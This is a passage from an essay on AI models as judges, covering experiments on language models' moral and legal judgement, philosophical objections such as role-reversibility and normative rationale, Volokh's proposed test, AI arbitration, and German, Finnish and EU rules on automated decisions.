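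Across all 25 questions, the models' answers were closer to those of men, white people, older people and people with more education than to everyone else's. The pattern was slight, and differences on single questions were mostly too small to detect. It is also weak evidence of how models would do across countries, where moral views probably vary more than between groups in one survey.

Giving advice is an easier test than deciding, because an adviser can acknowledge several sides. Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, had Americans rate GPT-4o's answers to moral dilemmas alongside those of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. The raters found the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. This is some evidence against the claim that machines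 cannot say sensible things about right and wrong. But the raters were members of the public, and they may have been rewarding clear prose.

### How easily an advocate can sway a model

Judges hear arguments before they decide, so a machine judge would need to respond to good arguments without simply siding with the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each appeal, which Suttle and Lillis took as a sign that competent experts could disagree about the answer. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 models or model set-ups then acted as judge.

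Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, so if a judge model had looked only at the merits of the case, each advocate would have won half the time against any opponent. They therefore measured how far the results departed from an even split. Averaged over all the pairings, the stronger advocate won roughly 58 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the judge model (a departure of about 0.08 to 0.20). Between the most unevenly matched advocates, the stronger one won between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time. Results from the large closed models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were generally closer to an even split than those from the other models.

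A judge model that could not tell a strong argument from a weak one, and in effect chose at random, would score close to zero, so a low figure is not necessarily good. Suttle and Lillis ran further trials to check for this and found signs of it in at least some models. They also compared the models' verdicts with human experts' assessments of how strong the arguments were, because a high figure may mean that the better advocate made points that deserved to win. Some susceptibility to good advocacy is normal. Litigants pay a great deal for good barristers, presumably because human judges are persuadable too.

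Still, these cases matter most to Davis's argument, because the legal sources left competent judges divided. If the same model would have ruled the other way had the parties swapped lawyers, there is little reason to think it had a settled view of what justice required.

### What should a machine have to match?

Most of these experiments compared models with people who disagreed with each other. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), which deals with this disagreement directly, gave two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, to 123 retired judges and to versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. Nobody knows the correct sentence, so the researchers used the judges' average as a benchmark, and all the models came closer to it than the judges themselves did. They describe this as a minimal standard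 and argue that a model that beats it is closer to any plausible right answer.

That last step does not follow. Suppose five judges impose sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. The average is 8 years, and the judges differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A machine that always outputs 9 differs from it by only 1 year, so it scores much better. But if the right sentence is 5 years, the machine is off by 4 years, while the judges are off by 3.4 on average and two of them by only 1. A clerk who copied average sentences from a printed table would beat every model in the experiment on this benchmark without considering either case.

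The average sentence will be better than most individual sentences if judges' errors are random, because random errors tend to cancel out. But averaging preserves any error that judges share, such as underrating the harm of a certain offence. Whether the errors in rape sentences are mostly random or mostly shared is itself a moral question.

Consistency is valuable even where the right answer is unknown, because two people who have done the same thing should not get very different sentences. Human judges are often inconsistent. Katz and Zamir also found that models varied less than people, which they consider generally a virtue, though one with drawbacks. One drawback is that a mistake affects everyone. When magistrates differ, a rider treated too harshly by one might have done better in front of another, and the disagreement gives an appeal court a reason to look again. If a single model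 handled every case and made the same mistake, it would treat every rider in that position too harshly, and there would be no disagreement to prompt a review.

Agreement among several models is less reassuring than it seems. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), researchers had three people and three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) grade legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with each other moderately, at 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would give. But their rankings matched the human consensus only weakly, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.33. The researchers conclude that the models followed a pattern of their own and not human judgement. This is fair, but the three people agreed with each other at only 0.09, so no grader could have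 matched their consensus very closely.

A sensible benchmark would probably vary with the case. Nearly everyone agrees on some moral questions, such as whether to let an ambulance into the park, and a machine that gets those wrong is unfit whatever its average score. Where competent judges disagree, it makes little sense to hold a machine to a single right answer, since judges can't be held to one either. One can instead ask whether a competent judge could defend the machine's ruling, whether the ruling stays the same when details that shouldn't matter are changed, such as the parties' names, and whether it responds to changes that should matter. Somebody still has to decide which changes should matter. For example, people who accept Posner and Saran's data disagree about whether a defendant's being sympathetic should affect the ruling, and therefore about whether the judges or GPT-4o passed.

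Machines should also be compared with the judges litigants would actually get, who are often overworked. On present evidence, a machine might well apply rules more consistently than they do. Katz and Zamir's findings make it much less certain that a machine would be better at weighing a rule against a hardship the rule's makers never considered.

### Reasons

A magistrate who cancels a fine because the rider is well-spoken may reach the same result as a colleague who thought about fairness, but the difference shows when the next rider mumbles. Experiments that change one feature of a case at a time therefore reveal something about the reasons for a ruling as well as the result. GPT-4o's rulings changed with precedent but not with sympathy, so precedent was, in one plain sense, among its reasons. We can establish this without an explanation from the model.

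The explanations models give are less reliable evidence. Posner said in his lecture that it isn't clear whether a model's stated reasons are the motivations for its decision. Suttle and Lillis noticed that a judge model's final verdict occasionally seemed to contradict the reasoning it had just written. The form of a judgment can also mislead. Paar (2026), in *Justice Not Found*, argues that judging involves more than summarising the evidence, stating the law and giving an opinion, all of which an AI can do just as a judge would. Researchers also set models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1's answers could look professionally drafted to a non-expert, but the judges who marked them found "cardinal errors". Across the models, factual correctness averaged 72 per cent and the accuracy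 of legal reasoning was below 40 per cent. Those models are old now, and later ones may do much better, but the gap between how the answers looked and how good they were is a reason to have experts, and not only the public, assess a machine's reasoning.

Posner thinks machines face a further problem because human judges' published reasons can mislead too. Machines learn from what he calls the official story of law, the formal reasoning in judicial opinions, without access to the motives and pressures behind it. This might help with the difficulty Davis raised about separating moral reasons from prejudice and caution, because judges seldom write their prejudices down. A model that followed only the official story could be more principled than the judges who wrote it. But judges also leave out some of their better instincts, such as the feeling that a rule has become cruel in a particular case,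 which they rationalise as a point about precedent. The formalism of GPT-4o and GPT-5 is roughly what one would expect from models that treat the stated reasons as the real ones.

Licato would judge a machine by its arguments, not its motives. He proposes that it adopt the reading supported by the arguments that are hardest to defeat. Suppose the park now bans devices louder than 75 decibels, with reasonable exceptions, and a charity arrives for its annual picnic on scooters that reach 75.1. The machine would set out the arguments for an exception (police rarely stop drivers for going a tenth of a mile an hour too fast) and against one (a guard should enforce the rule consistently). People could inspect these arguments, which would make a bad ruling easier to challenge. But the persuasion experiment suggests that the argument a model finds hardest to defeat may only be the one with the best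 advocate.

### Experience and aims

None of these results shows whether a judge must have experiences or aims of her own. The Polish examiners complained that the models lacked empathy and ethical responsibility, but this was their opinion of what they had read, and they had no way to measure either quality. Even a model that matched the best human judges in every test would not refute Davis's argument that moral judgement needs a first-person perspective, but it would make it harder to say what a litigant loses when that perspective is absent.

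The claim about aims is easier to connect with the evidence. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 gave opposite advice about broken contracts without anyone telling them how much a promise matters, so machines no longer serve only the ends people spell out for them. But their makers' training choices presumably produced the difference, intentionally or not. People also get many of their values from their upbringing, but most people expect an adult to be able to examine those values, keep some and give up others for reasons she can defend later. A model that changes its advice when someone calls it an attorney has not shown that it can do this. Finding out would take longer experiments in which researchers repeatedly challenged a model's position with good and bad arguments and checked whether only the good ones changed it.

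It is also unclear how far a judge's aims should be her own. Litigants want her to think independently but not to pursue a private agenda, and a machine with no agenda might seem an improvement. Posner said that if a case could go either way, he wanted a human to flip the coin, "so we can argue about it". That reason for preferring people doesn't depend on their aims or on how well they decide.

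## Responsibility, legitimacy and the case for machine judges

Posner would still prefer a human coin-flipper however much machines improved. Several legal scholars have made fuller arguments of this kind. They grant, at least for the sake of argument, that a machine could fine exactly the people a good magistrate would, but they still object to letting it do so. By contrast, Volokh (2019) argues in *Chief Justice Robots* that courts should in principle accept a machine as a judge once it writes opinions as persuasive as a human judge's.

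### A judge who could be in the dock

People can catch some errors that machines miss, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect this argument for human judges to weaken as the technology improves. They propose a more lasting argument, which they call role-reversibility. In a democracy, whoever makes a decision about someone else should be open to the same kind of decision herself. The magistrate who fines the scooter rider could ride into the park next week and be judged by a colleague. She can therefore tell the rider that the town has imposed this rule on itself, and that today it happens to apply to the rider. Software that imposed the fine would not meet this requirement, because it can never be fined itself. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would accept robot judges only in a legal system that also had robot defendants.

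They think this matters even if it makes rulings no more accurate. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who reviewed the article for the online journal Jotwell, adds that litigants deserve a hearing from someone who can understand from the inside what a prison term or the loss of a benefit is like. He also repeats a warning from Bryson, Diamantis and Grant that if the law gave robots duties of their own, companies could use the robots to avoid liability, because punishing a robot achieves nothing.

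In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves other ends, which a court of machines might achieve differently. One of these ends is presumably to stop judges from imposing burdens that they and their friends will never bear. A machine with no property, friends or career has less reason to favour its own kind, though the company that built it may have interests to protect.

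Role-reversibility also holds only loosely between human judges and the people they judge. A judge who is a citizen generally can't face deportation, and a youth court judge will never again be a minor. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson ask only for "a meaningful sense" in which the roles could be inverted, which probably allows for such cases. If it does, role-reversibility depends partly on the judge's ability to imagine the other person's position.

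In a follow-up, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate it even in principle. A programmer could make software take 20 per cent off a fine for hardship, but a poor rider would then be entitled to the reduction, and people usually think of mercy as something nobody is entitled to. If that is right, a person should keep the power to cancel penalties, but it doesn't follow that the same person must decide whether a scooter is a vehicle.

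Role-reversibility gives little reason to limit normative interpretation in particular. Its main example is the criminal jury, and juries mostly decide facts. The argument counts as much against a machine finding that the rider was past the gate as against one deciding that the ban ought to cover her. It would still allow a machine to advise the magistrate on either question.

### Whether a machine's ruling has a reason behind it

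Ebrahimi Afrouzi doubts that role-reversibility rules out machine judges, but he has another objection to them. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) begins with a Martian, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who tracks every particle in the universe and can work out what ink will appear on the court's paper. The paper adds a "syntax monster", which predicts the same document from statistical patterns in earlier texts. Both predict every word correctly. Suppose the document orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can only tell him about particles, and the monster can only tell him which words tend to go together. Neither answer offers any justification for taking Tom's money, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably leave without paying.

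He argues that decisions by data-driven AI lack a normative rationale, meaning a basis that at least attempts to justify the decision. "There is a rule that says so" meets this low standard, even if the rule is foolish. Data-driven AI fails to meet it because it always bases its output on correlations, however accurate it becomes. The argument does not depend on whether machines are conscious or whether positivism is true. He claims only that most legal systems happen to require such a rationale from their judges and are right to do so.

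A machine's judgment would contain reasons, since by assumption it matches a human judge's word for word. Volokh thinks this is enough, saying a machine should give reasons that support its decision and avoiding saying it should explain how it reached it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that such reasons are produced after the decision. In many hard cases no outcome is clearly right beforehand, and the ruling is right partly because an acceptable process produced it. A ruling reached by correlation, with an argument attached afterwards, would lack that support even if the argument was good. A human judge could consider each case afresh, but that would make the machine's ruling redundant.

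He admits that juries are a problem for this view. They give no reasons, and twelve jurors may have voted "guilty" for different reasons. He suggests, without fully defending the idea, that juries only settle facts and that doing so needs no normative rationale. He accepts that, if so, a machine could serve on a jury.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi's account of how machines work is also open to challenge. He holds that when an AI system "decides" a case, it only predicts what people will regard as correct. When critics object that a judge's reasoning is just brain processes, he replies that they have confused two levels of description. But a defender of machines can make the same reply. At one level a language model may be correlating words, while at another its ruling depends on a precedent, as GPT-4o's rulings did in Posner and Saran's experiment. He answers that mental phenomena cannot be reduced to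 brain processes, whereas algorithms can be reduced to the electronics that run them. That answer seems to rely on a claim about minds and brains that he says elsewhere he doesn't need.

Oddly, the argument also seems to favor older software over a far more capable language model. The expert system with one typed-in rule about vehicles does apply a rule, so its answer seems to have the kind of basis he asks for, while the language model's answer would not.

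Still, among the arguments that don't depend on machines making mistakes, this one comes closest to supporting a descriptive limit. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would let a machine replace an economist who forecasts markets, and he doesn't object to breathalysers, which supply a fact while the demand comes from the law. But his argument also counts against automated payment orders, which judges in some places copy from software into a judgment. Those orders probably involve very little value judgement, so he would bar machines from some work that a descriptive limit would allow.

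He also describes a study relevant to such a limit, in which Balagopalan and colleagues compared two ways of training a program to enforce rules, such as a social media site's ban on hate speech. People are less likely to say that a post breaks the rule than to say that it is hate speech. A program trained only to recognise hate speech, and then used to remove it, therefore removes posts that people would have left up. A program trained on judgements about whether posts break the rule comes closer to what people would do. If people think the same way about a ban on vehicles in parks, some will call a slow scooter a vehicle but deny that its rider broke the ban. A machine that answered only the descriptive question and automatically issued fines on that basis would be harsher than the people whose language it had learned.

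### Hearing, arguing and changing the law

Some critics care more about whether people can argue with a ruling than about its basis. Avery (2026) brings together many of their arguments in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*. For Pasquale, due process means that one person hears another and has to respond to her arguments in good faith. Avery illustrates this with a case much like the scooter rider's, in which a woman goes to court to contest a fine. The software processes her statement, applies the rules perfectly and returns a correct answer, but nobody has listened to her or taken responsibility for the reasons.

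Much of this describes courts at their best. The rider may get less attention from a magistrate with forty fines to get through before lunch than from a program that answers each of her points and goes over them again when she objects. As for responsibility, people in many countries generally cannot sue a judge over a ruling, so the rider's real remedies are an appeal, publicity and, very occasionally, the judge's removal. A legal system could allow appeals against a machine too, and could probably withdraw a bad program more easily than remove a bad judge.

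The concern is harder to answer for the law as a whole. Avery draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who held that concepts such as democracy and social justice are essentially contested, meaning that people keep disagreeing about them and that this disagreement helps define them. Careful driving may be a more ordinary example. People have argued about what it requires in case after case as cars and roads changed. If a single model decided all those cases, the argument could stop. The standard could also change overnight when a company released a new version, without anyone having argued for the change.

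People might also lose the habit of arguing. Avery cites experiments by Salatino and colleagues (2025) in which people tended to defer to AI systems in morally complex decisions and took less responsibility for the result. He worries that legislators who let software draft their statutes could skip the negotiation and compromise that drafting now requires. Volokh is far more optimistic, but he notes in a footnote that if software replaced all junior lawyers, there might be no experienced lawyers left decades later to check its work.

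A legal system could reduce these dangers by reserving some cases for people. Most disputes over fines do nothing to develop the law, so if machines decided routine cases and people kept the appeals, much of the argument over the law would continue. Some would still be lost, because new problems often first appear in cases that look routine, and somebody has to notice that they are new. But these dangers are a fairly good reason for people to keep control of normative interpretation where it develops the law, even if they are no better at it than machines.

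### Whether machine-made law can be legitimate

Avery asks whether law keeps its authority when machines make it. He calls bias and opacity "easy" problems because people can at least imagine what solving them would involve. The "hard" problem is whether a ruling written by a machine is law in the full sense, even if a judge would have written the same words. He borrows the terms from the philosopher David Chalmers's work on consciousness. Some of the arguments he surveys, from Aristotle to Jürgen Habermas, base law's authority on people deliberating together. Others, including Davis's, rely on the first-person perspective that machines may lack.

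Courts already use automated systems in ways that make it less clear who wrote a ruling. In 2023 Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge, said he had put a paragraph by ChatGPT into a judgment. He already knew the answer, and found the paragraph "jolly useful". According to Avery, German courts use systems that sort cases, extract facts and assemble draft judgments. Avery takes seriously the objection that such uses have not measurably reduced public trust, but thinks it is too early to tell, partly because much of the work happens out of public view.

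Avery's own experiments suggest that courts may lose moral authority when they use AI. Participants considered a court ruling about what people may do in a public park. The text was always the same, but Avery told participants either that the court had worked alone, that it had used AI for research, or that it had merely approved a ruling that AI had researched and drafted. When AI had done both the research and the drafting, participants gave the ruling less moral authority, thought it less able to influence moral beliefs and connected it less with social norms. Using AI only for research also lowered the ratings, but by less. He found a similar pattern for legislation.

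Avery acknowledges that few such studies exist and that they rely on surveys with modest samples. His result is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the 2026 experiments in which human sign-off closed the gap in perceived fairness. Perhaps the participants were rating different things, since a procedure can seem fair while its result carries less moral weight.

Inferring whether a ruling is legitimate from how people respond to it is a larger step. Avery imagines two identical apples, only one of which strikes you as food. He suggests that, without some other explanation, a reasonable observer might conclude that the second isn't an apple. A more natural guess is that someone has told you something about the second apple, just as participants in the experiments had been told something about the rulings. If public respect were all that made law legitimate, machine-made law would become legitimate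 as soon as people got used to it, and a cruel regime's courts would be legitimate if enough people revered them. Courts do need public respect, because they depend on most people obeying without force. That is a good reason to introduce machines slowly and openly, but it only partly supports a descriptive limit, since even using AI for research reduced the court's authority somewhat.

### Judging a machine by its opinions

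Volokh would avoid most of this by considering "the output, not the method". He argues that if something diagnoses illnesses reliably enough, we should use it, whether or not we want to call it intelligent, and he would treat judging the same way. A machine judge would have to write opinions, because a result without an explanation would not be credible.

He proposes what he calls the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker who raced a steam drill in an American folk story. A program and, say, ten average human performers each do the same ten tasks, and a panel of ten experts rates the results without knowing who produced which. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human performer, because that is the person it would replace. For a supreme court, the program would be compared with the experienced appeal judges who are the usual candidates.

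When the task is to interpret law or apply it to facts, the panel would rate how persuasive each opinion is, because experts who are persuaded have concluded that the result is correct. Volokh notes that judges already write to persuade the parties, their colleagues and higher courts. Trial judges in Pennsylvania end some opinions by telling the appeal court that it should affirm their orders. He therefore thinks that a program able to write winning briefs would need only one more ability to be a judge, which is to construct an argument for each possible result and choose the most persuasive.

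He would introduce such programs in stages. They would start by translating for witnesses and writing briefs, then draft opinions for judges, then recommend results. If judges kept adopting the recommendations, the programs could receive what he calls the AI Promotion and make the decisions themselves. That last step would probably require constitutional changes in the United States.

Persuasiveness is a better test than it may seem, because where the law is unsettled, experts looking for the correct ruling will also choose the one whose reasons convince them. But experts who read only the opinions may not realise that a writer has left out an inconvenient witness. Volokh would test fact-finding separately, but a legal argument's persuasiveness depends partly on which facts the writer chooses to mention. The panel would also need expertise and time to check the opinions, as the Polish exam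 answers showed.

In a hard case, the opinions for both sides may be persuasive. Having one program write both would avoid the problem of unequal advocates in Suttle and Lillis's experiment, but the program might be better at some kinds of argument than others. If it wrote more convincingly about rules than hardship, it would tend to choose the stricter result, even though nobody had decided that strictness was right.

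A comparison of averages can also hide the failures that matter most. Suppose the panel scores opinions out of ten in ten cases, nine of them routine and one in which a rule works cruelly. A program scores 8 in each routine case and 2 in the cruel one, for an average of 7.4. Human judges score 7 in every case, so the program passes. Volokh, discussing interpreters, suggests weighting mistakes by their seriousness. That would help here too, but somebody would have to judge how serious each mistake was.

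Even a perfect test score would not answer the objections of Brennan-Marquez and Henderson or Ebrahimi Afrouzi, which are about who decides and on what basis. Volokh compares judging with diagnosis, and a patient who gets better has little reason to care how the doctor reached the diagnosis. But a litigant who loses often has to accept a result she believes is wrong, and the way the court reached it may be her only reason to accept it. The two sides seem to differ mainly on this point, and further tests of machines' opinions are unlikely to settle it.

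### Backlogs, cost and unequal treatment

Volokh expects machine judges to be cheaper and quicker than people, freer of some biases, and more accessible to poor and middle-class litigants. He predicts that businesses wanting to spend less on lawyers would fund brief-writing software, which courts could then adapt at little cost. This was a forecast, and sound figures on savings are hard to find because courts have mostly used software to assist judges rather than replace them. Even Estonia has only "allegedly" piloted its much-discussed machine for small claims, according to Avery.

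Volokh cites a study in which even professional medical interpreters had an error rate of 25 per cent, so it would be unreasonable to demand perfection from interpreting software in court. Human judges also vary widely in the sentences they give for the same case. Ebrahimi Afrouzi mentions evidence linking harsher decisions to judges who have not had lunch. The best-known study of this, on parole hearings in Israel, is weak evidence because critics found that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last before a break.

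The argument from delay depends on how bad a wrongful fine is compared with a long wait. Suppose a thousand riders a year contest their fines, and the magistrates have time for 400 of them and decide 90 per cent of those correctly. At the end of the year, 360 riders have a correct ruling, 40 have a wrong one and 600 are still waiting. A machine that decided all thousand cases but was right only 85 per cent of the time would give 850 riders a correct ruling and 150 a wrong one.

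The magistrates could then spend their time on appeals from the machine. If it upheld 700 fines and half of those riders appealed, the magistrates would have 350 hearings, which they could manage. But Ebrahimi Afrouzi sees no reason why every rider who lost wouldn't appeal on the ground that the ruling had no rationale. If they all did, the magistrates would face 700 hearings and the backlog would return.

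He also thinks backlogs and machines are not the only options, because courts are slow and inconsistent mainly because governments choose not to give them enough money and staff. He is right that governments could hire more magistrates, but that does not help a rider who has waited two years if her government has declined to do so. Poor litigants, who he says suffer most from the present system, might gain the most from quick rulings. They would probably also be the first to have their cases decided by a machine, while richer people paid for private human judges.

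Consistency is another argument for machine judges, but it conflicts with mercy. A magistrate who spares one rider and not the next has treated them unequally, so anyone who values both consistency and mercy has to decide how much inconsistency to accept.

### Parties who choose a machine

Arbitration is a useful test of these arguments because the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, and courts normally enforce the result without rehearing the case. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit provider, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone. At launch, both sides had to agree to use it. The software summarised their claims and, after they had a chance to correct the summary, assessed the evidence and drafted an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviewed the draft, with the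 power to change it, and issued the final award. The association planned to extend the service to other kinds of dispute.

In Volokh's terms, this automated arbitrator had not yet been promoted to judge, because it proposed results and a person decided. But the association had not limited it to descriptive interpretation. A building contract may require the builder to finish within a reasonable time, and the system then has to judge what was reasonable when it drafts the award. The service's legitimacy depended on the parties' agreement and the human arbitrator's approval.

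The parties' agreement answers some of the objections well. Role-reversibility concerns the power citizens hold over each other in a democracy, whereas two companies that choose their own procedure are arguably governing themselves. Tom could hardly dismiss the syntax monster's ruling if he had signed a contract to pay whatever it decided. Two people may settle a dispute by tossing a coin, even though the result has no normative rationale. The human arbitrator can supply a rationale anyway if she considers the reasons in the machine's draft and adopts them as her own. But Ebrahimi Afrouzi warns that overworked reviewers may find it too tempting simply to approve what a machine has written.

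How much the parties' agreement to use a machine judge matters depends on how they reached it. Two construction companies that have lawyers and choose the machine after their dispute begins know roughly what they are giving up. A customer who accepts AI arbitration in the small print of a phone contract probably does not, though American courts often enforce arbitration clauses in such contracts.

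The parties also cannot consent on behalf of everyone else. Arbitration is usually private, and its awards do not bind later courts. If cheap AI arbitration drew most construction disputes away from the courts, judges would have fewer chances to develop the law on what builders owe their clients, including clients who had never used the service.

The scooter rider has not agreed to anything, and the town can fine her anyway. A court could ask her whether she wanted a machine or a magistrate. But if the machine could rule next week and the magistrate in two years, her choosing the machine would be weak evidence that she accepted it as a judge.

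## How existing laws separate factual from evaluative decisions

Public authorities have used computers for decades to send out tax bills and work out benefits, so some legislatures have already had to decide which decisions a machine may make alone. Germany and Finland have both passed laws with limits that resemble a limit to descriptive interpretation, though they differ somewhat in which decisions they allow.

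### Germany's section 35a

In German law, an administrative act is an official decision that settles an individual case. Tax bills and red traffic lights are examples. Since January 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a machine to issue such an act entirely by itself on two conditions. According to the text in lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, a legal provision must permit the automation, and the decision must involve neither *Ermessen* (discretion) nor a *Beurteilungsspielraum* (margin of assessment).

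Many statutes have the form "if this condition holds, the authority may do that". Discretion is the authority's power to choose whether to act once the condition holds. If a town may exempt riders from its park ban, an official who finds that a rider qualifies can still choose whether to exempt her. A margin of assessment is the authority's power to judge for itself whether the condition holds, with only limited review by a court. School exams are the usual example. A court may find that the examiner overlooked a page of the answer, but it will not normally mark the paper again.

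German lawyers call a decision "bound" when the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment, so the law determines the result once the facts are known. Ludwigs and Velling (2023) report in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht* that the parliamentary committee behind section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act wanted to confine full automation to bound decisions, because it thought that exercising discretion and assessing an individual case both require a human act of will.

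Nearly every household in Germany owes a flat monthly public broadcasting fee. The broadcasting treaty (*§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*) lets the regional broadcasters issue fee notices automatically where there is neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. The fee meets this condition. Suppose a woman registers a new address and ignores the broadcaster's letters. A computer can check that she is an adult, that she lives there and that nobody else in the flat is paying. If those facts are right, she owes the monthly fee multiplied by the number of months, which the computer can also calculate.

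A rule against automating decisions that involve a margin of assessment would almost certainly cover staff vetting at Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office. The Bundestag's *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), an act passed in May 2026 to cut bureaucracy in the interior ministry's field, requires the office to judge a candidate's trustworthiness by an overall appraisal of the individual case. The act lists possible grounds for doubt, including an abandoned criminal investigation, a history of heavy drinking and a secret that somebody could use to blackmail the candidate, but doesn't fix how much each one counts. German courts usually leave judgements about a person's suitability for public service largely to the authority, so the office almost certainly has a margin of assessment.

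A criminal conviction with a fine of at least 60 daily rates in the past five years normally rules a candidate out. A machine could find the conviction in a register, but because the rule applies only "normally", somebody has to check whether the case is exceptional. Ludwigs and Velling mention the same difficulty with statutes that give an authority discretion but indicate the result it should usually reach.

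### Where the German test and the value judgement come apart

The test works well for these examples, but it does not really measure whether a decision requires a value judgement. Under the same broadcasting treaty, a broadcaster must exempt people in cases of particular hardship, so it has no discretion once there is hardship. If the courts review the finding of hardship in full, the broadcaster has no margin of assessment either. Deciding whether a student's poverty amounts to particular hardship still takes a value judgement, and the treaty's wording would allow a machine to make it.

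This happens because discretion and margins of assessment partly concern whether the authority or the court makes the final decision. German doctrine can treat "hardship" as having a single correct application, which a court will identify if necessary, even though finding it requires weighing values. Dworkin would probably have accepted this, but it makes the German test a poor substitute for a limit on normative interpretation.

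Some German scholars would therefore also exclude provisions whose indeterminate terms are hard to apply, even where the authority has no margin. They argue that the legislature was worried about this difficulty, which doesn't depend on how closely a court checks the result. Ludwigs and Velling reply that the wording of section 35a hardly allows this exclusion and that nothing in the section's history supports it. They seem right about the text, though their opponents have identified a gap in it.

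Ludwigs and Velling would also allow automation in some cases where a statute grants discretion but only one choice would be lawful, so the decision is bound in substance. They accept this where the reason is general, such as an internal guideline that fixes the outcome for a whole class of cases. If the reason lies in the peculiar facts of one case, they doubt that an algorithm could recognise it, at least for now. If a town issued a guideline that it would exempt every rider over 70, and no other decision would be lawful, a machine might be able to grant the exemptions, because the officials who wrote the guideline would already have made the value judgement.

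German tax and social security law use a different test. *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* (Guckelberger, 2024) explains that those authorities may automate a decision as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the case. A difficult question about hardship could be such a reason. The test is more flexible, but it lets the authority decide when an official is needed, and an authority with a large backlog may refer few cases to one.

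Under the general law, if a person reports facts that are important to her case and that the automatic procedure would miss, the authority must take them into account, usually by passing the case to an official. This catches some cases that the legislature had not foreseen, provided that the person knows what to report. Subject to the constitution, the legislature can override section 35a by passing a special statute that allows automation despite discretion. Ludwigs and Velling therefore describe the section's restriction on automating discretionary decisions as having only a warning function.

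### Finland's rule

Finland added a rule on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023. Under section 53e, an authority may decide a matter automatically if it has judged in advance that nothing in the matter would require case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. In either case, the system must follow processing rules that people have written beforehand based on the applicable law.

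This rule would treat the hardship exemption differently, because a Finnish authority could not rely on the argument that a court would review its finding in full. The authority would have to decide whether hardship needs individual consideration, and would probably conclude that it does. An official could then decide that a student's circumstances amounted to hardship, and the machine could work out the dates and issue the decision. The Finnish rule separates issues within a case, whereas section 35a mostly sorts whole decisions.

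Finland's requirement of written processing rules matters at least as much. The older expert system could decide applications because its rule about vehicles was typed in, but a program that learned from thousands of old files which applicants tended to get an exemption could not decide them on that basis, however accurate it was. The requirement therefore excludes much of the predictive work that supporters of a descriptive limit would allow, at least where the machine's output becomes the decision.

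But the authority still has considerable freedom to decide what needs individual consideration. It might define hardship as having an income below a certain figure, so that the machine only has to check a number. This could be a sensible way to handle thousands of applications, or it could unfairly exclude someone with a slightly higher income and a very sick child. A person affected by an automated decision must generally be able to ask the authority for a free review, so that parent could challenge the decision by requesting one.

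### The EU AI Act and the courts

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is closer to the scooter rider's case because it covers courts. It classifies as high-risk any AI system intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. The same classification covers systems for similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must meet requirements that include data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight.

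The Act has no general exemption for descriptive work. A tool that finds precedents for a judge and one that recommends a reading of "vehicle" are both high-risk by default. A system can avoid that classification if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence the outcome. The preamble gives anonymising judgments as an example of purely administrative help that is not high-risk. The classification therefore depends mostly on how far the system can affect the ruling. That seems sensible, because a prompt or a choice of training data can strongly influence even a report of a word's ordinary meaning.

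The preamble to the EU AI Act says that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Preambles help courts interpret EU legislation but do not create duties by themselves, and the Act's list of prohibited practices does not include machine judging. The binding article on oversight requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

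These duties were due to apply to court systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, European judges using language models have to rely mainly on national law, data protection law and their courts' own guidance.

### Can people agree on what is evaluative?

If machines are barred from normative interpretation, somebody has to decide which provisions or issues they may handle. If competent lawyers would decide this very differently, whoever made the decision could set the limit wherever they wanted.

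In a 2024 study, researchers wanted to know how much legislation a computer could process automatically, and they regarded open-textured words as the main obstacle. They paired up 20 law students from Maastricht University and had each pair read parts of four European texts: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a directive on data protection in law enforcement, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. Each student read about 5,000 words and listed the open-textured ones. The students used four questions to identify them, including whether the word lacked a single definition or a numerical threshold and whether it was value-laden.

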